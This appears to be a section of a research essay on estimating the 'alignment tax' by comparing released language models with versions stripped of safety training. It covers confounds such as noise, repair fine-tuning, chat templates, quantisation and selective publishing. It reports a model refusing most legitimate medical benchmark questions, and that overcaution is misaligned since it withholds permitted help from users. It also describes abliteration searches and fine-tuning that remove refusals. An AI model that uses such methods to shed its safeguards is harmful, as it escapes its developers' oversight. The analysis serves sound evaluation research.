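If removing safety training lowers a model's scores by a point or two, that matters little to a court that uses the model to translate its rulings. But if someone is trying to measure whether safety training itself lowered scores by a point or two, damage from the removal can cancel the effect or reverse its sign.

Damage this small is also hard to detect. Suppose a released model and its stripped version differ on 10 per cent of a benchmark's questions, in that one gets the question right and the other gets it wrong. With n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

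√(0.10 / n)

Young's MMLU-Pro sample has 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of 1 point and a 95 per cent interval of about 2 points either way. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 15,000 questions, but GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 and HumanEval has 164.

Arditi and colleagues report that, apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, every score after ablation stayed within the 99 per cent confidence interval around the original. On GSM8K, with standard errors like those in Young's 2025 comparison, such an interval extends more than 3 points in each direction, so a 2-point loss would fall within it. On TruthfulQA, the drop for most models was likewise too small to distinguish from noise, and was noticeable only because scores fell consistently across models.

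Averaging over many models or benchmarks reduces noise, but it can also hide changes in a particular model or on a particular test. DECCP changed three models' GSM8K scores by −0.99, −0.91 and +1.51 points, which average to only −0.13. A tester who wants to know the effect on one of those models has to use that model's own result. Similarly, a stripped model can lose 13 points on one programming test while its average over five tests falls by only a few.

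## Derivatives trained on new data or run with changed templates

A stripped model's score can also change because someone trained it on new data or a tester ran it with different software settings. Either can shift the score by more than the alignment tax, and neither is necessarily related to safety training.

### Three histories behind a compliant model

Some publishers tune a released chat model on compliant answers, which should override its safety training but also teach it whatever else the examples contain.

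Others edit the weights first and then tune the model to repair the damage. *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated* is an ablated model that its maker tuned with direct preference optimisation, according to its page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The maker credits this tuning with recovering "the performance loss due to the abliteration process", and the page lists a GSM8K score of 71.8.

The "uncensored" models of 2023 were made differently. Willison explains in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* that WizardLM was Meta's base model LLaMA, tuned on 70,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. To make an uncensored version, Cognitive Computations removed the answers that contained refusals or moralising and trained a new WizardLM on the rest. Hugging Face lists the filtered dataset at 55,000 rows, so the filter removed about a fifth of the original.

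This model never had official safety training, so there was none to strip. This matters most when comparing a later version, *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* on Hugging Face, with Meta's own Llama 2 chat model. The two share only their pretraining. They learned from different instruction data, and Meta's model also had preference training, so the difference between their scores can't be attributed to safety training alone.

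Comparing the uncensored WizardLM with the ordinary one makes more sense, provided both use the same base model. This resembles the experiment of dropping the safety data and shares its drawback of a smaller training set. But the ordinary WizardLM learned to refuse by imitating gpt-3.5-turbo, so the comparison measures the capability loss from that training, not from the safety training Meta gave its chat model.

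Filtering may not remove all caution either. Cognitive Computations warns in its notes to *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored* that no model is "truly uncensored", because LLaMA itself has ethical beliefs. Caution that comes from pretraining is not a defect in this comparison, since the counterfactual model would share it.

### Practice on the test

New training data often raises a score by making the model familiar with the kind of question on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 base models. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then tuned every model on the same practice data, using other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and other mathematics problems for GSM8K, and both gaps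 shrank to about half a point.

They also produced such a gap deliberately by tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The tuning did not involve removing refusals, but someone who saw only the scores could have mistakenly concluded that the copies had recovered performance lost to safety training.

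Practice with a test's format may be enough to raise a model's score. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones when the test compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with listed options, the newer models did better than the older ones. If the newer models had simply memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats.

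A model may need only a few examples of a task in its training data to get better at it. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for examples of benchmark tasks in the training data of Vicuna and Alpaca, two models tuned from LLaMA. Vicuna's data included 33 examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on it by 10.6 per cent. Alpaca's data included none, and it beat LLaMA by 3.1 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets differed in many other ways.

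The choice of tuning data also affects measured accuracy. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points across the tuned versions. Two people who stripped the same model and then tuned it on different data could get very different estimates of its tax.

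Training on new data can evidently teach a model real skill as well as familiarity, and that skill would also inflate an estimate of the tax. Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with versions that other groups had tuned for mathematics, which led it by an average of 27 points in published results. They trained all of the models further on the benchmark's own questions, mostly by rewarding whichever answer a model gave most often. The average lead almost disappeared, but a version that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

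*Ablating Safety* shows the problem in models tuned to stop refusing. Three small Qwen models scored an average of 0.46 out of 1 on 30 legitimate computer-security tasks and refused 17 per cent of them. After training on security examples designed to suppress refusals, they refused none and scored 0.87. Even if every refused task went from 0 to a perfect 1, that would explain at most 0.17 of the 0.41 gain, so at least 0.24 came from better answers to tasks the models had already attempted.

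New training can also lower a derivative's score. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that tuning on general instructions can make a model worse at using information in its prompt. A derivative tuned on short questions and answers might therefore do worse on a test with long documents. A tester might then conclude that safety training had helped the original model read those documents.

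### Losing refusals as a by-product

Training meant only to improve a model can also weaken its refusals. If a stripped model scores higher than the original, the same training may have caused both the higher score and the weaker refusals, so the score doesn't by itself show that refusals were holding the original back.

Cao and colleagues compared the effects of tuning chat models on five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), MedQA (medical exam questions), and GSM8K (math word problems). They used LoRA to tune each of seven models on each dataset three times, and counted a model's refusals as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

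| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal, out of 21 | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | 15 | 15 points |

Training on GSM8K or MedQA mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B began to answer a request for instructions on robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on GSM8K.

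Training all of a model's weights had a larger effect than LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had complied with 0.7 and 3.1 per cent of the harmful requests. After full training on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca, they complied with 41 to 84 per cent.

A publisher who wants a better general assistant might therefore produce one that scores higher and refuses less, even though refusals had not lowered the original model's score. *Ablating Safety* gives a small example. As a control, Isaac and Gervais trained the three Qwen models only on harmless general examples. The models' average score on general tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.88, while unsafe compliance rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Each model received only ten harmful requests, so that rise is about six more answers out of 30. Still, a tester who knew only the before and after figures could easily have concluded, wrongly, that safety training had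 lowered the original score by 14 points.

Cao and colleagues found that, in runs that weakened refusal, compliance rose by 9 of its eventual 22 points in the first eighth of training. A short repair run on general instructions may therefore remove refusals that the edit missed, and a tester could wrongly attribute their removal to the edit rather than the repair data.

### Templates, quantisation and decoding

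Two models can also get different scores because they were tested under different conditions, such as with different chat templates. A chat template adds markers around each message and places the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. A model is post-trained on a particular layout, so changing the template can change its answers even when the question and the weights stay the same.

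Applying a chat template can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested models on questions with varying numbers of documents in the prompt. In one setting, the template raised accuracy from 14.62 to 67.53 per cent with no documents, but lowered it from 67.93 to 35.15 per cent with 14 documents. Adding documents therefore appeared to help without the template and hurt with it.

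Part of the explanation was a limit on answer length. With the template, Llama 2 tended to begin with a polite introduction and reach the limit before giving the answer. These cut-off replies made up 53.6 per cent of its errors with no documents and 68.8 per cent with 14. With a higher limit, Llama 3's accuracy was far more stable, at 77.74 per cent with no documents and 80.77 per cent with 14. A length limit could distort estimates of the tax in the same way, because some stripped models write longer answers than the originals.

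Other measurements of the template's effect are smaller. *On the Loss of Context-awareness* reports that one official chat model scored above 99 per cent at finding a sentence hidden in a long text without the template, and 96.10 per cent with it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models with and without their chat templates, and the template lowered accuracy in all six. The researchers therefore left it out of most of their experiments. That is reasonable if every model gets the same treatment, but the resulting scores are not comparable with scores obtained with the template.

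A template can also switch off a model's written-out reasoning. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a community page on Hugging Face that compares stripped versions of a small Gemma 4 model, lists MMLU-Pro scores of about 44 per cent, while Google's published figure is about 69. The page's tester attributes the lower scores to using a template without reasoning and taking the option with the highest probability, whereas Google let the model write out an answer. Subtracting Google's 69 from a stripped version's 44 would give a tax of −25 points even if safety training had no effect.

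Temperature is a decoding setting that controls how randomly software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that a DeepSeek reasoning model answered only 38 to 44 per cent of 100 GSM8K questions correctly at temperature 0, well below its published scores. Changing the prompt format did not close the gap, and the published tests had used a temperature of 0.6, so the researchers attributed the gap to temperature. That explanation is plausible, but there are other possible causes, such as the length limit.

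Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This rounds the weights, and different programs round them differently. One might turn 0.37 into 0.35 and another into 0.4. Rounding a single weight differently has little effect, but a model has billions of weights. If the released model and the stripped model were quantised with different programs, their scores could differ even if stripping had changed nothing.

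Fafuła ran into both problems while studying stock predictions. An early pilot compared a released model with a stripped one, each quantised to four bits by a different program. The stripped model seemed more confident, because it no longer gave low confidence ratings. Fafuła then repeated the study with the original 16-bit weights and got the opposite result for Gemma, with the share of predictions at a confidence of 0.60 or less rising from 16 per cent in the released model to 30 per cent in the stripped one. The pilot had other faults, including a modified template, so quantisation may not fully explain its main finding, but either way that finding was not a reliable effect of stripping.

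Even the clean study had to be partly rerun, because the stripped Gemma came with an outdated chat template. The template garbled the system prompt by wrapping it in computer code and replacing its line breaks with symbols. Fafuła discarded all of that model's results and ran it again with the released model's template, leaving the weights unchanged. The stripped model's extra optimism was even clearer in the new run, so the faulty template had probably hidden part of a real effect.

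Comparing the template files would not have been enough. Qwen's two templates also differed, but they produced the same number of tokens in all 1,080 cases that Fafuła checked, and the text was identical. A tester needs to compare the text that the models receive.

The size of this error is easy to define. Let a be the set-up for the released model and b the set-up for the stripped one, including the template, quantisation and decoding settings. The measured difference is

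Φ(M_S, b) − Φ(M₁, a) = [Φ(M_S, a) − Φ(M₁, a)] + [Φ(M_S, b) − Φ(M_S, a)]

The right-hand bracket is the error from changing the set-up, and it is zero if both models use set-up *a*. This is usually the right solution for a purely ablated model, because both models learned the same template. It works less well when the models learned different ones. The uncensored WizardLM learned the layout of another model, Vicuna, so Meta's template would put it at a disadvantage. A tester can run both models with both templates and report all four scores, which at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the template.

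### Does repair bring a model closer to the counterfactual?

A sensible argument for using a retrained model as the control is that the weight edit may have lowered the model's score by several points that the counterfactual model would never have lost. If further training restores those points, the retrained model's score should be closer to the counterfactual model's. Skipping that training to keep the comparison pure could make the estimate worse.

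Repairing an edited model sometimes brings the estimated tax closer to the true value. Suppose the counterfactual model would score 72, the released model scores 70, and the edited model scores 67. The true tax is 2, but the estimate from the edited model is −3. If repair raises the edited model's score to 71, the estimate becomes 1, which is much closer to 2.

But the tester doesn't know the 72, so they can't tell when to stop. Another week of training might bring the score to 75 and the estimated tax to 5. The repair data is an added treatment that can improve any model, damaged or not. NeuralDaredevil's maker reports that tuning recovered the lost performance, but the edited model may have regained its old abilities or learned new ones that added the same number of points. This distinction matters for estimating the tax, even if it doesn't matter to someone who just wants a useful model.

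### Giving the unstripped model the same training

The remedy is to give the released model the same extra training. Let T(M) be a model M after that training. The usual comparison is between the retrained stripped model and the untouched released model, and it splits into two parts:

Φ(T(M_S)) − Φ(M₁) = [Φ(T(M_S)) − Φ(T(M₁))] + [Φ(T(M₁)) − Φ(M₁)]

The right-hand bracket is the effect of the new data on the ordinary model. It contributes to the apparent tax even though it involves no stripping. The left-hand bracket compares two models with the same extra training, so it is the better estimate of the tax. In the example above, if the repair data raised the released model from 70 to 74, the apparent tax of 1 would be the sum of 4 points from the new data and −3 from the comparison between the two retrained models.

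*Ablating Safety* reports scores for Qwen models trained on general examples together with security examples meant to suppress refusals. These models scored 0.86 on general tasks, 0.12 above the original models, but models trained on the general examples alone scored 0.88. Compared with this control, the apparent gain of 0.12 becomes a loss of 0.02, which is too small to mean much with 20 questions per model.

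Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this kind of control on an advantage they had created themselves. Their practised copies led the original models by 22.3 points on GSM8K solely because of the practice. After both groups received the same further training, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

However, equal scores after training on new data don't prove that safety training caused no loss of capability. If safety training had weakened a model's arithmetic, enough new training could restore it, and the model might then score the same as the one it is compared with.

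The extra training may also weaken the control's refusals. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in every run by Cao and colleagues. In *Ablating Safety*, models trained only on general examples gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 13 per cent for models trained only on the refusal-suppressing examples. The tester is then comparing two models that have both lost some of their safety training. Mathematics or medical questions would usually be a safer choice than general instructions, but given the OLMo result, a tester has to count refusals again after training.

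For a model tuned on compliant answers, the control needs the same number of examples, similar in length and style, with harmless requests in place of the ones that teach compliance. Using the same examples would strip the control's safety training too. For an uncensored model built from a base model, the natural control is the same base model tuned on the unfiltered data, with enough ordinary examples removed to make the two datasets equal in size.

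One training run per model is not enough. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points and once by 26. Benchmark scores may vary less, but detecting a loss of one or two points still requires several runs.

Even with many runs, both models still start from weights that have been through safety training. If that training erased a fact and the new data doesn't contain it, neither model will know it, so comparing them won't reveal the loss.

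## Which stripped models get published and compared

A tester who needs a stripped version of a popular model can often download one. Young looked for public stripped versions of ten released models and found them for nine. The maker of each version probably tried many edits and published one they judged good enough. Users then downloaded some versions and ignored others, and people who compare stripped models often start with the popular ones. If any of these people choose by benchmark score, the versions that get studied will score better than stripped models usually do, and the estimated tax will be too high.

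### How much the best of many gains by luck

Suppose that n stripped versions of a model are equally good, and that their scores differ only through bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation s. If their true score is μ, the highest of the n measured scores will on average be

μ + c s

where c depends only on n. It is 0.56 for two versions and grows slowly after that:

| Versions tested | Average lead of the highest score | In points, if s = 0.7 | In points, if s = 3.9 |
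|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 1.9s | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.5s | 1.8 | 9.8 |

Young reports standard errors of 0.7 to 3.9 points for single benchmark scores. Even with a standard error of 0.7, someone who tests 20 equally good versions and reports the best score will typically find a spurious gain of more than a point.

The right-hand column probably exaggerates the problem. A standard error includes the luck of which questions are on the test, but all the versions answer the same questions, so that luck affects them in much the same way. For example, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a community comparison of 23 published versions of one small model, found that sixteen versions scored slightly above the original on GSM8K. Those sixteen scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.55 points, although a single score at that level has a standard error of about 0.9.

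Luck could still explain which of the sixteen came first. The top version beat their average by 1.1 points. Given the spread in scores, chance alone would give the best of sixteen a lead of about 1.0. Two of the sixteen have identical weights but scored 87.9 and 88.3.

Companies that release models can gain from the same effect. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a few providers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 Arena points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 64 per cent. Experiments on the real Arena showed that submitting several versions can help a provider even when the underlying models are identical.

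This kind of selection can also make the tax look too small. If a developer's published score is high partly because of luck, a stripped version that someone else tests once will look worse by comparison. A tester should therefore retest the released model instead of copying its score from the developer's announcement.

### What the makers choose by

Makers may choose which stripped model to publish by measures other than benchmark score. Heretic, the tool that Young used, typically tries about 100 candidate edits per search. The first 30 are random, and the rest concentrate on the kinds of edit that have worked so far. Heretic scores each candidate on its first-token divergence and on how many of 100 harmful prompts the edited model still refuses, using stock phrases to identify refusals. From every search, Young chose the candidate with the fewest refusals among those whose divergence stayed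 under a fixed limit, breaking ties in favor of lower divergence.

Choosing by one measure raises another only if the two are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the chosen version's average lead on the benchmark is

ρ c s

Across Young's edited models, first-token divergence was almost uncorrelated with capability (−0.03). If the correlation is as weak within a single search, picking the candidate with the lowest divergence out of 100 would raise the benchmark score by less than a tenth of s. Picking the one with the fewest refusals could lower the score, because stronger edits tend to do more damage. A search like this is therefore not a serious source of bias in benchmark scores.

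Selection makes the refusal counts look better than they should. When Young scored 46 of the finished models again on the same prompts, 27 had more refusals than the search had recorded, 10 had fewer and 9 had the same number. The typical increase was only one refusal in 100, but new prompts can make a much bigger difference. The publisher of one stripped Qwen3.8-27B reports no refusals on the 100 prompts from the search, but on Young's new prompts the automatic judge classified 26.4 per cent of the model's answers as refusals. Some of that gap comes from the change of judge and the different mix of prompts rather than from selection.

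Young also ran the same method on the same model twice, and the chosen edits left 59 and 63 refusals out of 100. A maker would have had far more reason to publish a model with zero refusals than either of these. Repeating a search is an easy way to get a better result. For plain ablation of Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the random seed cut the remaining refusals on the search prompts from 55 to 20.

Choosing models after seeing their benchmark scores biases the comparison. Young's results show how large this bias can be. Across all 42 models that the rule selected, the average change on five benchmarks was −0.5 points. If a tester keeps only the best-scoring of the four or five edits that Young made of each of the ten released models, the average change becomes +0.1 points, and eight of the ten models appear to improve after stripping. On HumanEval alone, the same choice moves the average change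 from −0.3 points to +1.1. A tester who saw only those ten edits would conclude that safety training had lowered the models' programming scores by about a point.

### Published versions can be better or much worse

Of the eight public releases that Young tested, two refused more than the best rule-chosen edit of the same model and two were about equal to it. The other four refused less, and their average capability changes ranged from −0.94 to −0.15 points.

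Young measured the low refusal rates of those four on new prompts, so they can't be luck on the makers' own test prompts. The makers seem to have accepted larger changes to the model. On harmless prompts, the four diverged from the originals by 0.085 to 0.151 per token, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for the best rule-chosen edits. The four show that a clean edit is possible, but not how often makers manage one, because the comparison can't include unpublished failures.

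But makers also publish poor edits. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 published versions of a larger model. Their MMLU-Pro scores changed by between 0.0 and −22.4 points, with an average of −4.6. The worst came from a maker whose method is meant for larger models and who described this version as a test. At least six of the 12 did not load until Abliterlitics repaired their files, so some makers may do little testing before they publish.

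Compliance with harmful requests varied just as widely. The original complied with 21.0 per cent of 400 requests, and the stripped versions with between 23.8 and 89.8 per cent. The lowest figure for a stripped version came from one whose maker had tried to unlock only computer-security requests. The highest came from a version by huihui-ai, the publisher that both Yoon and colleagues and Fafuła relied on. That version lost 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 14.3 on TruthfulQA, while another maker's version complied with 85.8 per cent of the requests and lost only 2.0 and 4.6 points. A well-known publisher's version therefore need not be the least damaged. The huihui-ai versions in the Yoon and Fafuła studies were edits of other models, so they may not have had similar damage.

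The figures that makers publish about their edits aren't a reliable guide either. Abliterlitics remeasured the first-token divergence of ten small Gemma versions whose makers had reported it. One maker had reported 0.0006, but Abliterlitics measured 0.0536, or 89 times as much. The other nine had reported about 3 to 33 times as much divergence as Abliterlitics found, so the pattern doesn't look like deliberate flattery. Abliterlitics attributes most of the differences to makers using other prompts or another calculation, so users still can't rank versions by the reported numbers.

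### The most downloaded version

The most popular versions don't reliably score well. In the comparison of 23 small Gemma versions, the most downloaded had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next, but it was among the most damaged and still refused 28 per cent of the harmful requests. Abliterlitics attributes its popularity to the story that an AI agent had built it autonomously, and to the large following of the person who promoted it.

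The estimated tax for this one released model therefore depends heavily on how a tester picks the stripped version. In points, it would be:

| Stripped version used | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on that test | +2.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Fewest refusals | +0.2 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Median of the 23 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Average of the 23 | −4.4 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Most downloaded | −20.9 | −11.7 | −14.4 |
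| Lowest score on that test | −26.5 | −12.5 | −14.6 |

Selecting versions by score raises the estimate, as the arithmetic predicts, but selecting by popularity lowers it a lot here because the popular version was so damaged. Published versions therefore don't always make stripping look better than it is. The direction of the bias depends on how people choose a version, and they may choose which one to download because it comes with a catchy story.

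The average and the median differ because a few versions did very badly. Neither measures the effect of ablation alone, since seven of the 23 versions had further training or were not ablations at all. One of these seven was advertised as uncensored but complied with 123 of 400 harmful requests, exactly as many as the original. The 23 are also not a random sample of the versions people have made, or even of those they have published, because Abliterlitics chose them by popularity and recency.

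### When choosing the best is the right thing to do

A tester who wants to know how dangerous it is to release a model's weights should test the most capable stripped version, because someone who means to misuse the model can choose that version too. Averaging its results with those of 20 clumsy edits would understate the risk. Young similarly warns that the number of refusals left after a limited search is an upper bound, since a more determined maker can remove more of them.

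The maker's skill also matters. If one maker's edit does less damage than another's, the edited model's score should be closer to the counterfactual model's, so a tester estimating the tax has good reason to prefer that model. This is the strongest argument for using a carefully chosen public version instead of an average one.

But a high score can also come from luck or from a side effect that happens to suit the test, so it doesn't prove that stripping did little damage. Suppose safety training didn't lower a model's score, so the true tax is zero, and stripping lowers the score by one point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The estimated tax would then be about 1.3 points using the best of ten stripped versions, 1.8 using the best of 20, and 2.8 using the best of 100.

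The best stripped score keeps rising as more hobbyists edit the released model, while the counterfactual model's score stays the same. With enough versions, the best stripped score will pass the counterfactual score, and a tester can't tell from the scores when that has happened. The best version's score measures what someone can get out of the released weights, not the tax, even if the two numbers are sometimes close.

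### Choosing without looking at the score

The simplest remedy is to set the rule for choosing a version before seeing any benchmark results. Young's rule meets this condition because it uses only refusals and divergence. A tester who relies on public versions can do something similar by taking every model from one publisher, as Yoon and colleagues did. The result then reflects that publisher's methods, including the damage they cause, but no one has chosen the versions for their scores on the test.

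Fresh test questions help when someone has already chosen by score. Suppose that 20 versions really do differ in ability, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that noise adds another 1.5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 points, and the best of the 20 will appear to beat the average by about 3.4. On new questions, only the real part of that lead remains:

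3.4 × 1² / (1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.0

A tester who has only one benchmark can use half of the questions to choose a version and the other half to score it. Luck in the choice then doesn't inflate the reported score. The chosen version's remaining lead over the average version is real, so that version is still not typical.

To find out what stripping typically does, a tester has to evaluate every finished model and report all the results. Including every candidate from an automated search would distort the average, because some of Young's candidates moved the model more than 100 times as far as the limit allowed, and nobody would use them. It is better to repeat the whole procedure, including the search and the selection rule, with different random seeds and then test each finished model. Young did this once for each edit of the two smallest models. Young's evaluation jobs took about 23 minutes each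 on average, so testing ten finished models would take only about four hours on one machine.

The report should include failed attempts. Young's results include the plain ablation of Gemma-4-31B, which refused as often as the original. A maker would probably have thrown that version away. A tester who uses public versions should also check for copies. Two of the most damaged versions in the 23-model comparison are nearly identical, and so are two of the good ones. Counting each pair once lowers the average loss on GSM8K from 4.4 points to 3.9.

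## Refusals scored as wrong answers

A stripped model can outscore the released one with no additional knowledge, because it answers questions that the released model refuses. Most benchmarks have no separate category for refusals, so the grading software finds no correct answer and gives no credit. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a refused question typically scores zero, which makes it look the same as a real failure.

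### Two numbers inside one score

Raw accuracy, which counts refusals as wrong, is a product:

raw accuracy = share answered × answered-only accuracy

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, recorded refusals separately, so their results show both factors. They tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It refused 222 questions, or 17.4 per cent. Of the 1,051 it answered, it got 1,015 right and 36 wrong. Its answered-only accuracy was therefore 96.6 per cent, and its raw accuracy was

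(1,051 / 1,273) × (1,015 / 1,051) = 0.826 × 0.966 ≈ 0.797

or 79.7 per cent. Three other models, GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6, refused almost nothing and scored between 94.3 and 96.0 per cent. Fable 5 comes last by a wide margin on raw accuracy and first by a narrow one on answered-only accuracy.

Outsiders can't strip the safety training from Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps the weights private. But if someone did, and the stripped model answered every question with the same 96.6 per cent accuracy, its raw score would rise by about 17 points. A tester who saw only the two raw scores would report that safety training had greatly reduced the model's medical knowledge, even though both versions had the same knowledge.

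Nobody can observe how Fable 5 would have done on the 222 questions it refused, but its accuracy on the full test would have been between 79.7 per cent, if it had got them all wrong, and (1,015 + 222) / 1,273, or 97.2 per cent, if it had got them all right. In general, the lower limit is the raw accuracy and the upper limit is the raw accuracy plus the share refused. The lower limit is very pessimistic for a multiple-choice test, because with four options per question, blind guessing on the refused ones would raise the expected score to 84.1 per cent.

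The other models' answers suggest that Fable 5 would have scored near the top of the range without refusals. It missed 258 questions, counting refusals, and the other three models all answered 215 of these correctly. Fable 5 answered at most 36 of those 215 wrongly, so it refused at least 179. If it knew the answers to those 179 and had given them, it would have scored at least 93.8 per cent.

Okonkwo and colleagues are right to conclude that difficulty doesn't explain most of the misses, but 215 out of 258 is not an unusual proportion. The other three models made so few errors that all three must have been right on at least 85 per cent of the whole test, so a random selection of MedQA questions would look much like the refused ones.

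### The other benchmarks

Fable 5 also refused questions on five of the other seven benchmarks in the study. The percentages below include a few worked out from the published counts:

| Benchmark | Refused | Raw accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | Upper limit | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.0 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 76.6 |
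| MedXpertQA (specialist exams), text | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | about 70 | 54.6 |
| MedXpertQA, with images | 8.0 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 41.5 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 21.6 |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 99.4 | 0.4 | 67 | 99.7 | 27.7 |

The MedXpertQA results are the best evidence of Fable 5's competence, because it leads on both versions even when refusals count as wrong. On PubMedQA and PathVQA, Fable 5 trails the best other model if refusals count as wrong and beats it if they don't.

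Neither score means much when a model refuses nearly everything, as Fable 5 did on RareBench. Each of the benchmark's 1,122 cases lists a patient's symptoms, and the model has to name the ten most likely diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 cases and gave one answer that the software couldn't read, which left six. Okonkwo and colleagues report that its first diagnosis was right 0.36 per cent of the time and say they computed this on the six responses. That can't be right, because a single correct answer out of six would be 16.7 per cent. The figure is 4 out of all 1,122 cases. Fable 5 was right in four of the six, or 67 per cent, but with so few answers the 95 per cent interval runs from about 30 to 90 per cent.

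Okonkwo and colleagues then repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt. Fable 5 answered 104 of them, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4 per cent of those. The other models scored 20.9 to 27.7 per cent, but on the whole benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases are not a representative sample. One RareBench collection, made up mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, supplied 624 of the 1,115 refused cases but only 2 of the 104 answers, while a much smaller collection of 82 cases supplied 42. Fable 5 may be better at diagnosis, or it may have answered the easier cases. Scoring the other models on the same 104 cases would help to settle this.

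### When answered-only accuracy misleads

The same difficulty affects every answered-only score. Let r be the share of questions refused, a the accuracy on the answered questions, and b the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. Its accuracy on the full test would be (1 − r)a + rb, so answered-only accuracy overstates it by

a − [(1 − r)a + rb] = r(a − b)

Answered-only accuracy is correct only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. It is too high if the refused questions are harder for the model, and too low if they are easier.

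Okonkwo and colleagues' claim that Fable 5 equals or beats every other model depends on how well it would have done on the questions it refused. To match the best of the other models on PubMedQA, it would need to get 116 of the 200 refused questions right, or 58 per cent, which seems likely given that it got 81.3 per cent of the questions it answered right. To match GPT-5 on MedQA, it would need 207 of 222, or 93 per cent. The claim is therefore much more likely to hold for PubMedQA than for MedQA.

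The largest errors arise when a model refuses because it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and declines the other 30. Its answered-only accuracy is 100 per cent. A stripped version with the same knowledge that attempts every question, with no lucky guesses, gets 70 per cent. Answered-only accuracy makes the stripped version look 30 points worse, while raw accuracy is 70 per cent for both and correctly shows no change in knowledge.

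*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) analyses this relationship mathematically. At a given refusal rate, a model keeps more of its raw accuracy when more of its refusals fall on questions it would have got wrong. The model in the example would drop to 49 per cent raw accuracy if it refused 30 questions at random, but would stay at 70 per cent if it refused exactly the 30 it didn't know.

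A tester can sometimes tell which kind of refusal a model gave by asking it to guess. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu et al., 2026) gave models questions from Japanese medical licensing exams with the images removed, and models in the GPT-5 family declined a small fraction of them. When asked to guess anyway, the models turned out to have been uncertain. This works less well for safety refusals, because a model that refuses a question as dangerous will probably refuse to guess too.

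Safety refusals tend to depend on a question's topic instead. MedQA's questions come from different steps of the licensing exam, and 92.3 per cent of Fable 5's refusals were in Step 1, which covers basic science. The model refused about 30 per cent of Step 1 questions but only 3 per cent of the later ones. Its score on the questions it answered therefore gives too little weight to basic science.

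The remedy is to calculate answered-only accuracy for each step and weight the steps by their share of the full test. For example, if Fable 5 got 94 per cent of the Step 1 questions it answered and 98.7 per cent of the later ones, its answered-only accuracy would be 96.6 per cent and the reweighted figure 96.2. (The step accuracies are invented but fit the published total.) The correction is small here because accuracy is high throughout. It also assumes that the refused Step 1 questions resemble the answered ones, which might be false if, for example, the refusals are concentrated in microbiology.

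Reweighting doesn't help when a model gives very few answers. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biological data analysis, ran the later Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of 100 drug-research tasks and got answers to seven. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model numerically with Claude Opus 5 because the samples had shrunk and the tasks each model attempted differed in difficulty.

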